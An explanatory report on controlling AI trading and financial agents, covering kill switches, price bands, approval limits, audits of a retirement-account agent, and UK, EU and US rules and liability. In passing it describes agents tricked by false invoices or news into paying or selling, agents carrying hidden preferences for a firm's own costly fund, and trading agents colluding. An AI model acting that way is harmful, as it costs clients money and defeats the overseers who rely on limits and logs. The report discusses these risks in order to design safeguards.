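RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling all of them. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades and venues it uses, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders.

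ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, began a joint review of pre-trade controls with national regulators in 2024, prompted partly by Citigroup's accident. Its February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading gives supervisors guidance on applying the rules. In the UK, the FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls covered firms that trade with their own money. The regulator found improvements since its 2018 review but weaknesses at some firms, including in testing and surveillance for market abuse.

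These rules apply to an LLM agent just as they do to an older program. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in guidance published on 24 November 2026, the FCA told firms they must understand how much autonomy their AI systems have and which controls can manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations". But the market access rule covers only trading in securities, so it would not stop an agent that pays a company's invoices from emptying the company's bank account.

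### Limits for a customer's own agent

Customers can now give an agent access to their money without going through a broker's trading desk. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on the day the FCA published its guidance. According to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*, Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times since its US launch in September. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online.

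An agent is safest when it has only the permissions it needs to do its job. An agent that compares savings accounts needs to read balances but not move money. One that trades shares needs to place orders but not withdraw cash. Without permission to withdraw, someone who tricks the trading agent could still make it buy a bad share, but couldn't make it send them money directly.

A small, separate account caps losses, as it does for Robinhood's customers, unless it refills automatically from savings. The owner should have to approve each top-up.

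Approval thresholds have a similar gap. If the customer must approve any payment above $500, an agent can make 20 payments of $499 without asking, for a total of $9,980. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the rule, for example if a fraudster sends it 20 small invoices. A second limit of, say, $1,000 on the day's total would stop the third payment. Very low thresholds create another problem, because a customer who gets 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

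A delay gives people time to notice a mistake without having to approve every transaction. A bank might let an agent pay a customer's existing electricity supplier immediately but hold the first payment to anyone new for 24 hours. Delays work much less well for trading, since an order to sell may be useless a day later. A practical arrangement is to let the agent trade at once but delay transfers out of the account.

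Banks and brokers can enforce such limits only if they know they are dealing with an agent. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It says financial firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

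Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That protects customers from some mistakes, but it could lead some of them to give an agent their password. The agent's login would then look like the customer's, so the bank couldn't apply a lower limit to the agent.

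### Price bands, market-wide halts and cancelled trades

Limits on one firm or customer can't stop thousands of properly working systems from selling at the same time, so exchanges have their own limits that apply to everyone.

In the United States, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down sets a price band for each share around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is normally 5% in each direction, and nobody can trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

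Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it again. Neither fall triggers a halt after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, but they do so sparingly. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. Cancelling more would have saved Knight money but hurt some of the people who had traded with it in good faith. Suppose a faulty program sells a $40 share at $10. A trader buys 1,000 shares from it and immediately sells 1,000 to someone else at $30. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the trader owes 1,000 shares that now cost $40 each, and loses $10,000. Traders who fear this are less willing to buy in a crash,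 when buyers are needed. Price bands avoid much of the problem by preventing the bad trades.

### Whether halts calm a market

The five-second pause in E-mini futures on 6 May 2010 came just before prices recovered. Later episodes give a more mixed picture.

On 24 August 2015, US shares fell steeply at the opening after Asian markets fell overnight. Price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, according to SEC staff research published in December 2015. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, although the index never fell by much more than 5%.

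Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares it owns. That is hard to do when trading in some of those shares has paused or they have no reliable price. The bands could also slow a recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 has dropped to $70 and can rise by only 10% before each pause. It goes through three five-minute pauses, at $77, $84.70 and $93.17, before it can return to $100. US exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share, partly to avoid this.

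China's market-wide trading halts worked worse and lasted only four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index fell by 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The authorities suspended the system that night.

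Traders had good reason to sell quickly once the first pause ended, because a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. Suppose an investor needs cash by tomorrow and would have to spend $4 a share on emergency borrowing if unable to sell today. If there is a 10% chance that the market will close early, waiting costs an average of $0.40 a share. If the chance rises to 50%, the average cost rises to $2, so it makes sense to accept up to $2 less to sell now. Each sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

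Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the threat of a halt makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely. Evidence from actual trading is more mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examines shares in Taiwan, where exchange rules capped each day's price change. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for a similar effect near the lower limit was weak. This does not fit well with the usual account, in which people rush to sell.

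The magnet effect also can't explain everything that happened in China. Shares were already falling on bad economic news, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 26 January, with the circuit breaker gone, the Shanghai index fell more than 6%.

The US market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, three times within six minutes of the opening. The S&P 500 kept falling after the halt on two of those days, ending down 9.5% and 12%, but it never reached the 13% level that triggers a second halt. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, since traders returning after the first halt were still six percentage points from the next one. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging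 their own system, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts.

Trading pauses in single shares happen often enough to allow a better comparison. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared Nasdaq shares whose trading was paused with similar shares that kept trading. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. Pauses therefore seem more useful for correcting a wrong price than for calming people down. Five minutes may be enough to discover that false news or a broken program has moved the price, but if the bad news is true, people will still want to sell when trading resumes.

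### The Bank of England's kill-switch idea

Existing circuit breakers respond to price moves, whatever their cause. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was one of several questions she suggested simulations could explore, along with whether agents' goals could take account of the public interest. Some headlines made it sound like a plan.

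Breeden also said that having a human approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". This was a noticeable change of tone after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, 2026). In January, a committee of MPs had accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

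In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks that agents still play only a limited part in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to grow along with agents' authority.

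Breeden didn't say whether a market-wide switch would stop everyone or only AI systems. If it stopped everyone, it would differ from today's circuit breakers mainly in being triggered by evidence of faulty AI instead of a large price move. Someone would have to find that evidence within minutes. Researchers were still publishing rival explanations of the 2010 flash crash nine years later, even though some had records of every trade.

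Stopping only AI systems would require a reliable way to recognise their orders. RTS 6 already requires a firm to know which of its algorithms sent an order, but knowing the algorithm doesn't determine whether the order counts as AI trading. An LLM might choose a trade that a person then enters, or write a simple program that trades by fixed rules for months. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity and authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Labelling AI orders would help with honest firms, but a trader who expected to lose access in a crisis would have a reason to leave the label off.

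Even with perfect labels, stopping every AI agent could deepen a market fall, because AI agents buy as well as sell. Suppose that in a falling market AI agents want to sell 6,000 shares and buy 7,000, while people want to sell 4,000 and buy 2,000. Sell orders exceed buy orders by 1,000 shares. If the authorities stop every AI agent, the excess doubles to 2,000 shares, and the price will probably fall further.

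The switch could also stop trades that reduce risk. A bank that has sold protection against falling prices to a client may use software to sell futures as the market drops. If the switch stops that software, the bank's risk keeps growing. Exempting hedges would require another label, and a firm in trouble could describe almost any sale as a hedge.

A narrower switch would do less damage. If supervisors could trace the trouble to one model, they could ask its supplier to cut off access for trading, or ask each firm to stop the agents that use it. That would still remove some buyers and hedges but leave other systems running. Firms would need to know in advance which of their agents depend on which model. According to the Bank of England minutes for June, members of the AI Consortium suggested a routine that also starts by identifying the type of failure. The next steps are to find the signals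 that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply controls prepared beforehand.

They also distinguished a fast chain of failures, which might follow a supplier's outage within minutes, from shared errors that spread slowly and show up only when someone compares firms. A market-wide switch could help with fast failures, but like a daily loss limit, it is weak against slow errors because no single day looks bad enough to trigger it.

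Many markets have no central exchange that could halt all trading. Banks and funds trade currencies and most bonds directly with one another or through competing platforms, often in several countries at once. A British halt could move the selling to New York or Singapore, where fewer buyers might remain. For a halt to work, regulators would need to agree beforehand on how to coordinate it, including who decides when trading restarts.

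Cryptocurrency trading never stops, so there is no nightly close at which staff can check positions and no official closing price from which to measure a 7% fall. If one exchange pauses, prices keep moving elsewhere, and a customer with coins on the paused exchange may be unable to sell them to repay a loan on another. On 10 October 2025, a Friday evening in New York, crypto prices fell sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs on China. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass, and there was no market-wide halt to slow them.

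A daily loss limit needs a different design in markets that trade around the clock. If a 3% limit resets at midnight, an agent can lose 2.9% just before midnight and 2.9% of the remainder just after, a total of 5.7% in a few minutes, without triggering it. Measuring losses over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

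## Audits, supervision and who pays for the loss

Hard limits do little about an agent that makes slightly bad decisions every month but stays within the limits. To find that fault, someone has to examine how the agent makes decisions, preferably someone who didn't build it and whose pay doesn't depend on it.

### Auditing a retirement agent

Suppose an investment firm uses an LLM agent to manage retirement accounts. One client, Maria, is 58, has $400,000 in her account and plans to retire in 2033. Every month the agent reads her file and the news, chooses from a list of 30 funds and places orders. A useful audit would cover at least these areas:

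| What the auditor examines | A fault this would catch | A fault this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, and whom it serves | The agent prefers the firm's own expensive fund | Managers left the cheapest funds off the list |
| Data | Maria's file gives her retirement year as 2053 | The file is accurate, but Maria lost her job last week |
| Independent re-testing | The code reads a 0.6% fee as 0.006% | The written design ignores Maria's other pension, and the re-test follows the design |
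| Change records | An employee deleted an instruction about risk without approval | The AI supplier changed the model without telling the firm |
| Logs of each decision | A false news story caused a sale | The agent never considered a purchase it should have made |
| Supplier updates | The new version puts 15 percentage points more into shares for the same clients | The change affects only a type of client missing from the test cases |
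| Stress tests | The agent sells everything after a 30% fall | Other firms' agents sell at the same time |
| Client outcomes | Clients earn half a point a year less than a portfolio of equal risk | The fault began two months ago |

An auditor can't check an agent's objective just by reading its instructions, because training can give the agent a preference that the instructions don't mention. Suppose the firm's fund charges 0.60% a year and an outside fund that tracks the same index charges 0.10%. On a $400,000 account, the difference is $2,000 a year. The auditor can run the agent once, swap the two funds' names, and run it again. An agent that chooses by cost will pick the cheaper fund in both runs, whatever its name. If the agent picks the firm's name both times, the auditor has found a conflict of interest.

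A second team should do the re-test by rebuilding the calculation from the written design, because a team that starts from the firm's code may copy its mistakes. Simulations alone can miss such mistakes, as they did at AXA Rosenberg.

A log is most useful if the auditor can replay a decision from it. For that, it needs to record the exact version of the model, its settings, its full instructions, everything it read, the order it proposed and any changes the limits made to that order. Suppose the agent sold $60,000 of Maria's shares in April after reading a false report of a bank failure. Because an LLM can respond differently to the same input, the auditor runs the decision 20 times with the report and 20 times without it. If the agent sells 18 times with the report and once without it, the report almost certainly influenced the sale, whatever reason the agent gave. The auditor can't run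 this test once the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model.

Logs are weaker evidence about things that didn't happen. Two coding errors at Betterment switched off tax-loss harvesting in about 760 accounts. If there were 275,000 accounts in total, 0.28% were affected, and a random sample of 100 would have a 24% chance of including an affected one. An auditor would need to check nearly 1,100 accounts to have a 95% chance. It would be easier to search all the accounts for those where the client had switched harvesting on and owned a fund that fell sharply, but no loss had been harvested.

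Average results can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 950 clients earn 0.1 percentage points more than they would have elsewhere, and 50 earn 3 points less. The average shortfall is only about 0.06 points, so the auditor also needs separate results by age, account size and other characteristics.

### US guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors have issued guidance on this kind of checking since April 2011. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the original guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Banks were to test each model's logic, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with outcomes and review it at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk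 Management* (2026).

The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main kinds of check but lets their timing vary with the model. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

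The new text also keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and with enough standing to get changes made. Employees at AXA Rosenberg and Aegon spotted problems but lacked the standing to get them fixed promptly.

As reported, the new guidance excludes agentic AI. It does so in a footnote that also excludes generative AI and calls both "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also leaves out fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers models that learn from data, the second of the three generations of financial software, but not LLM agents or simple rule-based programs like Knight's order router. If a bank's LLM agent uses a statistical forecast to decide what to buy, the guidance applies to the forecast but not to the agent's decision.

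Banks are still responsible for controlling their agents, because in the same footnote the agencies tell them to use their own risk management to decide what controls an excluded system needs. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to work out the hardest questions for themselves. The agencies have reason to be cautious, because they wrote the guidance for systems that produce numerical estimates. A bank can compare a forecast of loan losses with actual losses, but it can't check an agent's decision to email a supplier in the same way. The agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI.

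Supervisors have since begun asking individual banks about agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, says the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve asked what limits banks place on agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, and whether a bank can trace an agent's decisions and shut it down. The report's sources are unnamed, and the three agencies declined to comment. According to the sources, supervisors were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do. Even so, a bank that can't answer these questions now has good reason to keep better logs.

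In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA expects brokers to supervise AI conversations with clients as strictly as any other client contact, and warns that old or limited data can distort what AI tools tell clients (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*).

### Good practice and near misses

The UK's FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. They include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

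An audit like the one of Maria's agent would have found several of the faults. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes firms that accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. One firm built a product around a single AI model and had to redesign it when the supplier retired the model. Others launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise a problem. The Paypers adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

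In one of the better examples, a firm that used AI to rewrite its replies to complaints first showed the new wording to a sample of customers, who found it clearer. Another firm designed its service to work with more than one AI supplier. According to Mondaq (2026), the FCA also suggests that firms negotiate contracts that give them notice of model updates. It warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in to correct an AI system. If staff keep having to intervene, the firm should consider changing the system.

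The FCA chose the firms in all these examples, and it has not published evidence that the good practices reduce losses. The argument for most of these practices is based on past failures such as AXA Rosenberg's.

The FCA also plans to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses. Legal 500 quotes Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, calling near-miss reporting for agentic AI a "regulatory priority". Firms have rarely published errors that their controls caught, so the reports could fill a large gap in the evidence. If ten firms report that the same model update made their agents try to sell everything, the FCA can warn other firms before anyone loses money.

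If every rejected order counts as a near miss, a firm whose limits block 500 orders a day will report so many that the serious cases will be hard to find. But if only errors that nearly cost millions count, the FCA will learn little about small faults that affect many savers. Firms also need to know that an honest report won't automatically bring a fine, or they will have a reason to describe near misses as routine.

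Other countries may follow similar principles. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, proposed 12 "sound practices", which FSB (2026) calls a menu that firms can adapt. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists subjects including board oversight, data, choice of model, explainability and human oversight. For agents, the proposal recommends clear boundaries and human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a set amount, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). It also suggests that firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

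Comparing an AI agent to an employee helps a firm set permissions, since a new employee wouldn't get access to every account on the first day. But the firm remains responsible in a way the comparison doesn't capture, because it can't discipline an agent or recover money from it. The FSB's practices are not binding, but Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors. It advises firms to keep a central list of their AI systems, and an auditor would have to start with that list.

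### What the EU AI Act leaves to financial law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI it classifies as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. These systems will need risk management, logs and human oversight. The duties were delayed and will now apply from December 2027.

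Trading and investment advice are not on the list. An agent that refuses Maria a loan could be high-risk, while one that invests all of her retirement account normally would not be. Some general provisions still apply to the investment agent, such as the ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation and the duty to make clear that a customer is dealing with AI. Most of the rules for such agents come from older financial laws, which require a firm giving personal investment advice to check that the advice suits the client. RTS 6 sets the rules for trading algorithms.

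Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under the Act wrongly assume a single system causes each incident, when several systems can cause harm by reacting to one another. This criticism applies to correlated selling, but better guidelines alone wouldn't make trading firms report it, because the reporting duty mainly covers high-risk systems.

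### Who repays the client

If a fault in an agent costs Maria $20,000, her chance of getting the money back depends heavily on how she came to use the agent.

If a registered US investment adviser ran it, the firm owed Maria a fiduciary duty. It had to give advice in her best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of her situation, and either remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them well enough for her to give informed consent. Using software doesn't change this. The duty doesn't guarantee good results, so she would have no claim just because markets fell. She would need to show that the firm had been careless or disloyal, and the logs and test results could be the best evidence for either side.

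The SEC can make a firm give up its gains and pay penalties, and it has often sent that money to clients. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that clients can't sue for damages under the main federal law on investment advisers, although they can seek to cancel the contract and recover their fees. To recover the $20,000, Maria would probably have to rely on state law or her contract, often through arbitration.

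Workplace retirement plans have stricter rules. Under ERISA, the US law on employee benefits, the people who run a plan must act prudently and solely in the interest of its members. If they break that duty, they may have to repay the plan's losses personally. They can hand investment decisions to an outside manager, but only to a registered adviser, bank or insurer that accepts the duty in writing. An AI agent can't take on this role, though the company that runs it might. The people running the plan would still have to choose that company carefully and keep checking its work.

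Maria can lose this protection when she makes the choices herself. A plan that gives members enough control and information is generally not liable for the results of their investment decisions, which could include letting their own AI agent choose the funds. Most individual retirement accounts are also outside ERISA's main duties. Even for a workplace plan, a paid adviser generally becomes a fiduciary only by regularly giving individual advice that is understood to be a primary basis for investment decisions. A single chatbot answer may not meet that test. A 2024 US Labor Department rule would have covered more one-off advice, but courts blocked it before it took effect.

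Whether a tool is regulated can also depend on whether it gives general information or personal advice. "Index funds usually cost less" is general information, while "at 58, you should move $100,000 into this index fund" is personal advice. A chatbot that knows someone's age and savings can easily move from one to the other within a conversation, perhaps without the user noticing. FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told MPs in October that tools giving only general information are currently outside UK regulation, according to Legal 500. He said this boundary may eventually have to move, but that this was a question for Parliament and society.

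The FCA was due to review the boundary within three to six months of the Mills Review in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). In October it instead asked AI companies to add clear disclaimers. According to Mondaq, the FCA didn't say whether these would be voluntary. Disclaimers may correct some people's belief that they are entitled to compensation, but may not make anyone more careful. The FCA should test its disclaimers on users, because a different kind of warning, about a bank's financial interest, had no noticeable effect in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

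Maria has the least protection when she connects an outside agent to her brokerage account. The broker can argue that it only carried out valid orders. The agent's developer may say that it supplied a general tool, and the company behind the language model may never have dealt with her. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for such losses. The broker should correct its own mistakes, such as buying 500 shares when the agent ordered 50. But if the agent ordered 500 by mistake, Maria may have nobody to claim from. She may also struggle to recover a payment the agent made, because a bank could treat it as authorised once she had given the agent access.

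Four UK regulators, including the FCA, issued a joint statement on personal agents on 30 October 2026. Legal 500 reports that an organisation deploying an agent keeps its legal responsibilities however autonomous the agent is. The regulators also told businesses to consider who is accountable and how users can get compensation. The deploying organisation is clear when a bank offers its own agent, but less clear when a customer combines one company's model with another's software and a third company's trading account.

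Insurance could cover some of the losses, but a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Such lawsuits were rare in 2021, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many there are now, and many may be unrelated to financial losses.

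### A withdrawn proposal and an open question

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology used by brokers and advisers. If a firm's software put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate that effect, not just disclose it. In the case of Maria's agent, disclosing that the firm earned more from its own fund would not have been enough.

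Critics objected that the proposed rule defined technology too broadly. The definition would have covered almost any algorithm or model that predicted or guided investors' behaviour, so it could have included a simple retirement calculator or spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving existing duties in place. It had already used existing law against Schwab over misleading disclosures about cash holdings, but that settlement came more than three years after the disclosures ended.

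In June 2026 a group of House Democrats wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins, asking the SEC to clarify how it would regulate AI agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency for retail investors, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Demand SEC Oversight of AI Trading Agents*. The OECD summary is AI-generated and mentions no reply from the SEC.

### Are new rules needed?

Supporters of the current rules argue that a good rule about results applies whatever technology a firm uses. Regulators punished Knight, Citigroup, AXA Rosenberg and Betterment without needing a law about AI. A rule written for the language models of 2023 would probably fit today's agents badly, whereas the duty to act in a client's interest has lasted for decades. The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI, and that flexible rules are the best way to support growth when the technology is changing so fast.

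In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge by MPs that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened with AI, and said it would act if necessary. When the Bank consulted firms in 2022, many saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely. Its 2023 principles for managing model risk apply to any technology but include points relevant to AI. In April 2026, the Bank saw no evidence that firms were using generative or agentic AI in ways that endangered the whole financial system, though it warned that the risk could grow quickly.

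New rules can also deprive people of services they need. A robo-adviser that charges 0.25% a year earns $10 from a client with $4,000. If new testing and record-keeping cost $15 per client, the firm will probably stop accepting small accounts. Some of the people it turns away will then ask an unregulated chatbot and have less protection. The industry group TheCityUK, in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, reports that its members want more clarity on how existing rules apply to AI, and that some fear the FCA's examples could become detailed rules in practice. The problem with small accounts is real, though these firms also have an interest in avoiding costs.

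Critics reply that even flexible rules contain assumptions about who makes decisions. TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) explains, for insurance, that UK law uses terms such as "advising" and "arranging", which were written with human intermediaries in mind. Firms have to decide for themselves whether their AI is advising or arranging, so a company could offer much the same service as a human adviser under lighter supervision. Rules that depend on intent have a similar weakness, since two firms' trading programs can learn to collude without anyone at either firm intending it.

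Checking firms one at a time can also miss a risk they share. Suppose 100 funds use agents based on the same model, and each would respond to a false story by selling shares worth 0.2% of a day's trading volume. With daily volatility of 2% and Y equal to 1, the square-root rule predicts that one fund's sale lowers the price by about 0.09%, which no stress test of that fund would flag. Together, the funds would sell 20% of a day's volume, for a predicted fall of about 0.9%. The real fall could be much larger if they all sold within minutes. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review also identified shared dependence on AI as a risk outside the supervision of individual firms, though the review still considered the UK framework a "credible foundation".

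The UK Treasury can already designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party", which puts its services to the financial sector under the regulators' oversight. MPs wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, more than a year after the regime started, the Treasury had not designated any.

Regulators have used existing rules to penalize regulated firms over new software they control, so a general AI law for advisers and brokers would add little to their basic duties. But most of those penalties came years after the losses began, and they fell on firms that the regulator already supervised. The case for new rules is strongest where that approach can't work, as with a retail customer's own agent or a model that hundreds of firms share. Requiring replayable logs would help both in those cases and at regulated firms, and would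 cost much less than approving every agent in advance. The requirement would have to cover the companies that supply agents to the public, since Maria can't be expected to keep the logs herself.
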